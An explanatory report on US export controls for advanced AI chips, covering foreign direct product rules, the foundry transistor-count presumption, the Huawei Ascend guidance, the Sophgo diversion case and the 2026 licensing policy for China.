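The second row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table of all the versions then in force. Under that text, the advanced computing rule did not cover an accelerator made in Taiwan and sent to a Brazilian bank in São Paulo, because Brazil is in none of those D groups.

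The AI Diffusion Rule changed the wording to "destined to any location worldwide". BIS wanted a worldwide license requirement, partly because of reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without one. The November 2026 rule dropped that requirement, but Morrison Foerster says it kept the advanced computing rule's worldwide scope.

That scope now matters most in places where BIS had no authority over foreign-made chips before 2025. The new license requirement for Singapore and four other countries would have little effect without it, because a company could ship chips there directly from Taiwan without a license. The data center control also depends on it. If a data center in Norway starts supplying a Chinese company with a large amount of computing, BIS can require a license for that change of use only if the chips are subject to the EAR.

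The second part of the destination condition covers chip designs. It applies to technology for making a mask (the stencil that carries a circuit pattern), a wafer or a die if the company that develops it is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or has its ultimate parent there. If a design file describes a chip that meets the 3A090 limits and the designer used American software, BIS has authority over the file itself, even when one Chinese company sends it to another.

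### Why a covered chip may still need no license

The advanced computing rule applies worldwide, so it covers an H100 made in Taiwan and shipped to a French hospital. The supplier doesn't need a license, however, because no other part of the EAR requires one for that sale.

Until February 2022, the foreign direct product rules were in a section on prohibitions and in a footnote to the Entity List, which made it easier to confuse jurisdiction with a license requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) moved them into Part 734, which deals with jurisdiction, and put the license requirements for listed companies in a separate section.

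The license requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent began in November 2023 as an end-user control in section 744.23. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering upper-tier items to section 742.6. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS confirmed in 2026 guidance that the requirement still applied. The chips had been subject to the EAR throughout, so the uncertainty was only about whether they needed a license.

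### The other foreign direct product rules

The advanced computing rule can't cover a chip below the 3A090 limits, even if it comes from the same production line as an accelerator. Other versions of the foreign direct product rule can, because they depend on the buyer or the end use and cover a much wider range of products. The table leaves out the versions for military and space items.

| Version | Foreign-made products | Buyer, destination or use | Can it cover a plain switch chip? |
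|---|---|---|---|
| National security, (b) | products with a national security control | Country Groups D:1, E:1 and E:2 | no, but it may cover switching equipment in 4A003.g |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4, (e)(1)–(2) | any | transactions involving a company with the footnote | yes |
| Entity List, footnote 5, (e)(3) | certain chipmaking equipment | companies with the footnote; advanced chip plants in Macau or D:5 countries | no |
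| Russia and Belarus, (f)–(g) | anything on the control list; for some military buyers, any product | Russia, Belarus, occupied Crimea and the listed buyers | yes |
| Advanced computing, (h) | 3A090, 4A090, related .z items and technology | anywhere | no |
| Supercomputer, (i) | any | supercomputers in China or Macau | yes |
| Iran, (j) | most electronics on the control list | Iran and its government | yes |
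| Chipmaking equipment, (k) | certain advanced tools | Macau and D:5 countries | no |

"Any" product still has to come from the use of listed US technology or from a plant with an essential tool based on it.

#### Rules for listed companies

A footnote next to a company's name on the Entity List extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods sold to that company. Footnote 1 applies to Huawei and many of its affiliates. BIS created footnote 4 in October 2022 for 28 Chinese entities already on the list, many of them involved in supercomputing.

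The rules also apply to a seller that doesn't deal with the listed company directly, if it knows that its product will go into a part or machine that the listed company makes, buys or orders. For example, a South Korean firm that sells a switch chip to an equipment maker in Shenzhen is covered if it knows that Huawei has ordered the finished equipment. Footnote 1 also covers unfinished wafers, so a foundry can't avoid it by shipping wafers before the last manufacturing steps.

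The April 2026 text also covers companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November 2025, BIS suspended its ownership test for the Entity List for a year, so a seller should check whether the test applies again.

#### The supercomputer rule

The supercomputer rule covers any product a seller knows will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau, or help someone build, run or repair one. The license requirement it supports also covers supercomputers in the other D:5 countries, such as Myanmar. A foreign-made network card for a supercomputer in Myanmar would fall under that requirement only if something else made the card subject to US export law.

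For products, by contrast, the jurisdiction rule is broader than the supercomputer license requirement, because it covers 5A991 switches and the license requirement does not. A Taiwanese company's switch could therefore be subject to the EAR because it is going to a Chinese supercomputer, but not need a license under the supercomputer control.

#### The rules of December 2024

The two newest versions of the rule cover chipmaking tools. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips* (2025) lists them among the main changes in the December 2024 rule. The first covers advanced tools going to Macau or a D:5 country, and the second covers a longer list of tools going to companies with a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List, which BIS gave to certain Chinese companies involved in chipmaking. By April 2026, BIS had extended the second version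 to any plant in Macau or a D:5 country that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM chips, whether or not its owner is on the Entity List.

These rules add a third link to US technology. A tool can qualify because it contains a chip from a plant that uses US-derived equipment. A German machine designed without any American technology may be covered because of a controller chip made in Taiwan. Almost every modern tool contains such a chip, so toolmakers can't easily avoid the rule by replacing American parts.

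### US content and the de minimis rule

The de minimis rule is a separate route to jurisdiction, based on the share of American content in a product's value. The seller counts only controlled US content, meaning content that would itself need a license for the destination, and does not count the machines used to make the product.

Suppose a company in Taiwan sells a router for $20,000 that contains $4,000 of controlled American chips, or 20 percent of the price. That share makes the router subject to the EAR if it goes to Iran, where the limit is 10 percent, but not if it goes to China, where the limit is 25 percent. If the American chips wouldn't need a license for China, they don't count toward the China limit.

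Foreign direct product rules apply regardless of the percentage of US content in a product. A product outside all of these rules can still be subject to US export controls if its share of US content is too high.

Some foreign-made chipmaking tools can fall under US law if they contain even one American chip, are on the relevant list, and are going to a restricted buyer or country. BIS also disregards the percentage of US content under the November 2026 data center control. According to Morrison Foerster, a covered US-origin chip stays subject to that control after it is installed in a foreign server, however small its share of the server's value.

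### Two chips from one plant

A company in Singapore with no Chinese owner designs a custom accelerator and has it made in Taiwan. The chip does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 8,000 and it falls under 3A090.a.

The engineers draw the chip with American design software. The finished layout file is technology for producing a 3A090 chip and the direct product of that software, so BIS has authority over it. The company doesn't need a license to send the file to the foundry, because BIS doesn't require one for Taiwan and the company has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. If its parent were in Beijing, it would need a license.

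The foundry makes the wafers with American tools, which brings the chip under the rule. A Taiwanese packager then adds HBM from South Korea. The memory is also subject to the EAR, but shipping it to Taiwan for a Singaporean designer doesn't require a license. The foundry and packager both have duties to meet before they can release the chip.

Shipping the finished accelerators to Singapore does need a license. The exclusion for US-headquartered companies doesn't help, since the buyer's headquarters is in Singapore. The answer for this shipment has depended heavily on its date:

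| Date of the shipment | Subject to the EAR through the advanced computing rule? | License needed for Singapore? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | no | no |
| December 2025 | yes | yes on paper, but BIS wasn't enforcing the requirement |
| December 2026 | yes | yes |

The company could instead send the accelerators straight to a data center it owns in Japan. They would still be subject to the EAR, but the shipment wouldn't need a license unless the company knew of a restricted use, such as supplying a Chinese customer with computing above the threshold.

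The same company also designs a switch chip, which the same foundry makes on the same machines. The switch chip meets the technology condition of the advanced computing rule but, with a TPP of zero, belongs to none of the listed classes. If it also contains no controlled US content, its status depends on who gets it:

| Recipient | Subject to the EAR? | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own warehouse in Singapore | no | no |
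| A Chinese cloud company that isn't on the Entity List | no | no |
| Huawei | yes, through footnote 1 | yes |
| A Shenzhen firm using the chip in equipment that Huawei ordered | yes, if the seller knows | yes |
| An unlisted operator of a supercomputer in Wuxi | yes, if the seller knows | yes if the chip is in 3A991.p; not under the supercomputer control if it is in 5A991 |
| A phone company in Russia | yes | yes |

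If the company shipped the switch chips through a warehouse in Los Angeles, the chips would be subject to the EAR while they were there. The sale to the Chinese cloud company still probably wouldn't need a license, because the controls on 3A991.p and 5A991 are light.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also applied these rules to accelerators that Chinese companies design and make. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (May 2025) warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D might be violating US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item subject to the EAR if they know of a violation connected with it.

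Huawei's 910C does about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of roughly 12,500, so it meets the 3A090 thresholds. BIS says that such chips were probably designed with US software or technology, made with US-derived equipment, or both. Someone would probably have needed a license to send the design files to the factory, and another to send the finished chips back to Huawei or another seller. BIS presumes that no one obtained these licenses unless someone shows otherwise, so both transfers may have violated the rules. A third violation is possible if a company with a footnote 1 or 4 designation took part.

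BIS uses words such as "likely" and "high probability" throughout the guidance, so the guidance does not prove that any particular chip is illegal. But under the EAR, awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge, so the warning makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to people and companies in the United States and abroad.

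Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance also amounts to a prohibition for non-US companies, and that none of the license exceptions for advanced chips apply. BIS tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that BIS authorized the transfer of both the design and the chip. It makes an exception for people who get a chip only to analyze it, for example by taking it apart.

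Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* distinguishes these models from the original Ascend 910, which Huawei bought legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020. BIS's argument also wouldn't apply to a future chip that Huawei designed and made without any of the listed US technology, because General Prohibition 10 covers only items subject to the EAR. Replacing all of that technology would be hard, since a single essential tool is enough to bring a chip under the rule.

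#### The revised announcement and China's response

BIS originally went further in its press release than in the guidance, stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Decoder reported the policy in similar terms. BIS soon replaced the sentence in its release with a milder warning about the risks of using the chips, but its legal argument, which also has no geographical limit, stayed the same.

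The timing was awkward because the two governments had just agreed to a trade truce in Geneva (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). China's commerce ministry said the guidance was still discriminatory despite its new wording. It warned that anyone who carried out the US measures, or helped others do so, might violate China's law against foreign sanctions.

BIS may therefore penalize a data center company in a third country for running Ascend chips, and China may penalize it for canceling a Huawei order because of the guidance. The matter had become sensitive in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced a national project using Ascend servers that month and the ministry withdrew the remarks a day later.

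### The legal basis and the objections

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" for reasons such as national security. The act covers reexports and transfers by foreign companies as well as American ones. It does not clearly define how much American involvement brings a foreign-made product under US jurisdiction. BIS holds that using US technology, software or tools can be enough.

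American courts have had few chances to test that answer because the act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that companies normally use to challenge regulations in court. Foreign companies also have a practical reason to comply. TSMC, for example, can't run its most advanced plants without American spare parts and service, and BIS can cut off both.

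The main legal objection is that a government may regulate its own territory and citizens, but a sale from Taiwan to Singapore involves neither. US allies made this argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community said the measure violated international law, and Britain and France ordered companies to honor their contracts. The administration withdrew the measure after five months. The chip rules have met less open resistance, probably because many allies share US concerns about China and their chip industries depend on American tools.

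The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made concessions to allies. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries from its December 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Japan and the Netherlands had already put such equipment on their own control lists. This suggests BIS uses the foreign direct product rule partly as leverage, since a government can regain control over its companies' exports by adopting similar restrictions. In its November 2026 rule, BIS applies pressure more openly by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements.

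In 2025, allies and American AI companies complained that the AI Diffusion Rule would weaken competitiveness and innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. They objected to the worldwide license requirement and its limits on how many chips a country could buy, not to BIS's worldwide jurisdiction. BIS could drop the requirement and the limits but keep that jurisdiction, which by itself places very little burden on a buyer in France.

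The strongest commercial objection to the rule is that customers will try to avoid American technology. SEMI, a trade group for the chip equipment industry, warned of this in 2020 when the Commerce Department tightened the rule for Huawei. A foundry that used only Japanese, Dutch and Chinese machines based on no US technology could sell to anyone without BIS approval. No foundry can make the most advanced chips this way today, so the threat is remote for accelerators. It is more realistic for older chips and ordinary networking products, where Chinese and other non-American suppliers are stronger.

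Other governments can also copy the method. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, or containing Chinese rare earths worth as little as 0.1 percent of the product's value. The design closely resembled the US de minimis and foreign direct product rules, though American officials called the measure an overreach. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which gives it leverage over manufacturers similar to what the United States has through chipmaking tools. China suspended the measure for a year in November as part of a trade agreement with the United States.

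## What foundries and packagers must presume about a chip

A foundry often can't tell whether a chip it makes falls under 3A090. The customer's layout file shows every shape on every layer of the die, but TPP also depends on the finished chip's clock speed and number formats, and the foundry used to rely mostly on the customer for those. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries and packagers to assume that an advanced chip is an upper-tier data center chip unless they have certain kinds of evidence that it isn't.

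According to BIS (2025), a layout isn't enough for a foundry to tell whether a chip is controlled. Working out performance from a design file is hard, and the contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the file. The customer can also order a modest die from one company and have another company combine several into a package that exceeds the limits.

In October 2023, BIS warned foundries that a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors very likely needed a license, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. Nvidia's L4, for example, has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM but is in the upper tier.

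### The Sophgo case

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC, which needed a license to make chips for Huawei. The die matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo sold AI processors under its own name, so an order for a large, advanced die wouldn't have looked strange. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, although Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

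In a letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators wrote that Huawei had used a shell company to order "potentially millions" of chips. Outside estimates are two to three million dies. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, but Huawei could still order through another company. The foundry rule, which BIS issued the same week, therefore applies to all customers. The journalist Alper describes it as a response to the Sophgo case. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise presents it as an attempt to close China's "backdoor access" to foundries.

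### What the presumption covers

The rule concerns "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors. This category includes most recent chips in phones, cars and network switches. BIS chose the node as a criterion because a foundry can verify it immediately.

When a foundry or packager exports, reexports or transfers such a chip, it must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. ArentFox Schiff stresses the data center presumption. Without it, a foundry could accept that a chip with a TPP below 4800 was for gaming cards, which would take it out of the entry.

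The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. Broadcom classifies the switch chips it sells by their actual specifications, and computers that contain a chip keep their normal classification. A foundry can't rely on a customer's word alone, because BIS accepts only the kinds of evidence listed in a note to 3A090.a.

### A datasheet from a trusted designer

If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", a datasheet showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a is enough, regardless of the transistor count.

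BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell, Apple and Alphabet. Many start-ups, such as Groq and SambaNova, weren't among them. Applicants must satisfy BIS and other agencies that they comply with export controls and can prevent diversion. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't apply, because BIS thinks they might come under pressure to give foundries false information.

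Authorized status is a temporary alternative. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which are lists of close partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry the information needed for a quarterly report to BIS on the chips the designer buys.

With the report, the foundry submits a vetting form. The questions include whether the designer lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility, or has senior managers in common with a company on a US screening list. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it has to investigate further before going ahead.

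From the end of 2026, a designer will count as authorized only if it has also applied for approval, and the status ends 180 days after it applies. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the start of this requirement from April 13 to December 31. Read literally, the rule penalizes early applicants. If a company applied in June 2026 and BIS hasn't decided by the new year, the company is no longer authorized because its 180 days have run out. A company that applies on December 31 stays authorized until late June 2027.

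License Exception ACM, for chip manufacturing, covers chips that really are in the upper tier only if their designer has approved or authorized status. Since November 2026, a Taiwanese foundry has needed a license to send dies for these chips to a Malaysian packager, so the exception has become more useful.

### A transistor count from the packager

A foundry can also overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attesting that the package has fewer transistors than BIS's limit. Or an approved packager can package the chip and make the attestation. BIS's original list of 24 approved packagers includes Amkor, ASE, Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

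| Export completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 or later | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

The Bureau of Industry and Security left 2028 out of the text, presumably by mistake, since lowering the limit for one year would make little sense. One paragraph of the same note also mistakenly requires foundries to presume that a chip is controlled if its count is *below* the limit, whereas the preamble to the January 2025 rule has "exceeding".

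BIS allows two ways of counting transistors. The quick way is to multiply the die area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. This usually overestimates the count, because real chips aren't packed that tightly, but a result under the limit is enough to show that the chip is below it. For closer cases, the company can estimate the true number from the layout file with standard design-checking software.

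The method can decide the outcome. Nvidia's NVSwitch chip for the H100 generation has 25.1 billion transistors on a die of 294 square millimeters. Its process can fit roughly 140 million transistors into a square millimeter, so the quick method gives about 41 billion, which is over every limit. The layout method gives a number well below 30 billion. (Nvidia is an approved designer and can use a datasheet instead.)

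The quick method also leaves less room on newer processes. The table uses outside estimates of how many transistors TSMC's processes can hold.

| Process | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Largest die under 30 billion (mm²) | Largest die under 40 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,030 | 1,380 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 | 440 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 | 290 |
| 3 nm | 215 | 140 | 186 |

Any single die made at 16 nanometers passes because lithography limits its area to 858 square millimeters, but a 3-nanometer die less than a fifth of that size can fail.

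The transistor count covers the whole package, so splitting a design into several dies inside one package doesn't lower it. Memory dies presumably don't count. One of the 12-die HBM stacks in Nvidia's B300 systems has about 300 billion memory cells, each with its own transistor. If BIS included them, any package with such a stack would exceed the limit, and a separate limit for packages with HBM would be pointless.

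### Fewer options since November 2026

The November 2026 rule (91 FR 74970) limits the use of transistor counts. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

The most detailed account is 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, a transistor count no longer works and only the datasheet option remains. The article attributes the change to concern that Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia could split an AI chip into parts with few enough transistors and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

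On this account, the change affects far more than AI chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has 19 billion transistors, so until November an approved packager could clear it by confirming that count. That option is gone, and Xiaomi can't become an approved designer because its headquarters is in Beijing. TSMC or its packager would therefore need a license to send the processor to China, just as they would for an upper-tier data center chip.

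Israel's position is less clear. It is in Country Group D:4, but also in A:6, whose members the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has exempted from the chip license requirement for the D groups. BIS describes the change as applying to designers in "destinations which face a license requirement", which would let Israeli companies use transistor counts, but the newspaper's list would not. The difference matters because Israeli designers can't be authorized either, since Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5.

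### A switch chip and a custom accelerator

Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 switch chip has about 31 billion transistors. Its TPP is zero, but it triggers the presumption because TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometer process.

Suppose other companies design similar chips without HBM. An approved packager in Taiwan counts 31 billion transistors in each layout and wants to ship the chips to Shenzhen. The table shows what evidence the packager could use if the Korean account of the new rule is right.

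| Designer | December 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | datasheet | datasheet |
| Dutch start-up that hasn't applied for approval | datasheet, if it supplies the information for BIS | the packager's count, now below the limit |
| Singaporean start-up | none, unless BIS approves the company | none, unless BIS approves the company |
| Chinese company | none | none |

Where the table entry is "none", the packager needs a license even for a chip far below the 3A090 limits. The Dutch company's chip has 36 billion transistors, so it would also need a license in January unless the company had applied for approval.

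The presumption also affects the Singaporean company in the previous section, which wanted to send its own switch chips to its warehouse. By its real figures, the chip isn't subject to the EAR on that route. But if the foundry or packager ships it, that firm must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a. The chip then also falls under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, and the shipment needs a license. The company might take delivery in Taiwan and ship the chips itself, but BIS could regard that as evasion if the packager knew where they were going.

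The Californian start-up's slower design, for example, is a custom accelerator just outside both tiers. Its package contains HBM, and its 760-square-millimeter die would hold about 75 billion transistors if they were packed as tightly as the H100's. That estimate is far over 30 billion, so a transistor count can't overcome the presumption. The design also fits the 2023 warning sign, so the foundry should ask more questions in any case.

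The start-up's datasheet can overcome the presumption as long as the start-up is authorized. If it applies for approval on December 31, it has until late June 2027 to get an answer. After that, unless BIS has approved the start-up, the packager would have to treat the chip as upper-tier and get a license to ship it to Shanghai.

The start-up's faster design really is in the upper tier, and an honest datasheet would only confirm that.

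### Costs and enforcement

In January 2025, BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 375 more license applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, taking 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but the estimate can't include much of the work of investigating a customer or negotiating access to a layout file. When BIS extended the deadline in April 2026, it expected the extra time to allow 20 more designers to be approved.

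BIS argued that most designers could continue without a license, because Taiwan and the close partner countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. Chinese designers were affected sooner. In February 2025, the trade press reported that TSMC had told them it would withhold chips made at 16 nanometers or below unless an approved packager handled them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members make up nearly the whole US chip industry by revenue, also raised questions about specific provisions of the foundry rule in its comments (SIA 2025).

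The November change may reduce the business that the original rule brought to packagers. According to 이, the designers that relied on transistor counts were mainly small and medium-sized firms without approval. Samsung and five other South Korean companies are on the list of approved packagers. The newspaper expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business too.

For a year and a half, it was unclear how far BIS was enforcing the foundry rule. The presumption worked together with the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. In August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in effect. He wrote that BIS's announcement that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule had made it unclear which checks TSMC had to make before exporting unpackaged dies to non-approved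 designers outside China.

The presumption still applies, as BIS made clear by amending it in November. But BIS also rescinded the worldwide license requirement, which seems to leave part of the chairman's concern unresolved. If TSMC sends dies to an unapproved German designer, it may have to presume that they are upper-tier chips, even though Germany is not subject to a destination-based license requirement. TSMC would still need a license if the designer had a Chinese parent. The control on such shipments therefore depends on how well the foundry investigates who owns its customer, and Huawei used an intermediary to get around such checks.

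### What a transistor count misses

Chips use transistors for many things besides arithmetic. Nvidia's Spectrum-4 switch chip has about 100 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion, but a TPP of zero. Large laptop and server processors can also exceed the transistor-count limits, because much of their area is cache and general-purpose cores.

The test can also miss powerful chips. BIS wrote that a chip under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but Groq's first accelerator, an upper-tier chip, has only 26.8 billion transistors. An L4 would also pass from 2029 if the packager counted its transistors from the layout. Both chips would still fall under 3A090.a after overcoming the presumption, because their actual figures would not change. But a foundry that had followed the rule might never learn those figures.

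BIS's best argument for using a transistor count is that the foundry and packager can check it without trusting the customer. Packagers usually test finished chips with programs that the designer supplies, so a dishonest designer could lower the measured TPP by leaving out the fastest mode or setting a low clock speed. A trusted designer can still clear a chip with a high count by providing a datasheet.

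The chips that the transistor limit misses are harder to excuse, because a front company can design around a known limit. It could order a chip with 29 billion transistors, designed to do as much arithmetic as possible, and connect large numbers of the finished packages. Under the November rule, BIS no longer accepts transistor counts for designers in the countries it trusts least. A front company in Germany or Japan could still use a count, so BIS has to rely on foundries to find out who owns the company.

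## What follows from crossing a threshold

Once a chip meets the 3A090 limits and is subject to the EAR, BIS can require a license based on the chip's destination, where the company receiving it is headquartered, or its intended use.

### Country, headquarters and use

Since November 19, 2026, the country requirement has applied to Macau, to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to five countries that BIS added because of the risk of diversion. China and Russia are in D:5, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in D:4, and Kazakhstan in D:1. Close partners in A:5 or A:6 are exempt from the D-group requirement even if they are also in a D group, as Israel is. Germany, Japan and Taiwan aren't on the list.

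The headquarters test applies in every country except the United States. It depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not where either is registered. Alibaba is registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou, so a seller needs a license to ship an H200 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Frankfurt. A Chinese minority investor doesn't by itself bring a company under the test. The test also doesn't cover a delivery from California to a Chinese company's data center in Virginia, because nothing leaves the country.

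Since November, a start-up with no parent company can no longer escape the test by moving its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, because Singapore is one of the five added countries. A move to Tokyo might still formally avoid the test, though BIS would presumably ask whether the managers had really moved.

End-use controls can require a license for an export even if neither the country nor the company involved would make one necessary. One of these controls covers supercomputers, and the newest covers data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

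### The AI Diffusion Rule and the question of a gap

The AI Diffusion Rule would have made most of these distinctions matter less by requiring a license for upper-tier chips everywhere. It took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, but companies generally had until May 15 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

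BIS planned to let 18 close partners buy chips with few limits and to keep refusing sales to arms-embargoed countries. Each remaining country could get up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s, plus additional chips for data center operators that BIS had approved. A license exception let each buyer purchase up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

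In the meantime, sellers disagreed about whether the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. A company selling H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could argue that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement into provisions that BIS had promised not to enforce.

BIS rejected this argument in guidance dated May 31, 2026, because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. It read the promise as covering only requirements based on destination, and only for sales that didn't involve a company from Macau or a D:5 country.

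BIS has the stronger legal case, because announcing that a rule won't be enforced doesn't repeal it, and the regulations required a license for these sales throughout. But the confusion was understandable, and BIS took more than a year to clear it up. BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance didn't require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing their chips. That suggests BIS thought some chips had already been delivered without licenses. Without this assurance, an operator that learned its own chips had been delivered that way could have violated General Prohibition 10, which forbids using an item after a known violation, by continuing to use them.

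### The January 2026 policy for China and Macau

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company in China. It now reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth figure includes HBM and ordinary graphics memory, whether or not they share a package with the processor.

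| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200 NVL72) | 40,000 | 8,000 | no |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | yes |

The H200 is at about three quarters of each limit. The MI325X performs 2,614.9 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is only 81 points under the limit. The Blackwell processor exceeds both limits. The RTX 5090 is also a Blackwell chip, so a seller can't tell which policy applies from the generation name alone.

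A single Blackwell die with half the usual memory would have a TPP of 20,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, both within the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule was published. The regulatory text doesn't repeat that condition, but it limits sales to China to a share of US sales, so Nvidia couldn't make such a chip for China alone.

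The memory bandwidth limit may have a loophole. It excludes traffic to memory that a chip reaches over an interconnect if the applicant counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, which the policy doesn't limit. But the applicant has to report the interconnect bandwidth, so the reviewing agencies would see it.

#### Only from the United States

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The same H200 can therefore get very different treatment depending on its route:

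| Shipment of an H200 | Review policy |
|---|---|
| From the United States to a Chinese company in Shanghai | case by case |
| From Taiwan straight to the same company | presumption of denial |
| From the United States to that company's subsidiary in Frankfurt | presumption of denial |
| From the United States to a German company's plant in Shanghai | case by case |
| From the United States to a buyer in Myanmar | presumption of denial |

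TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before selling them to China under this policy. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money as an import tariff.

#### Supply, volume and testing

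The applicant must certify that its sales to China won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. Those sales also can't use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States. BIS can check the order book for delays. The foundry condition is harder to check because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes, and someone has to judge what TSMC would have made instead.

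The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. A chip sold only in China would have a limit of zero, and a custom accelerator that a cloud company rents out but never ships to customers apparently would too. The cap applies to each product separately, so the policy doesn't limit how much computing power China can buy in total.

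Before each shipment is exported, an independent laboratory must test a sample of it in the United States and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and can't earn anything from the sale except its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

The buyer also can't be a military user or a company on the Entity List, or let either use the chips remotely. The application must describe the buyer's physical security and list expected cloud customers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or any of several other countries.

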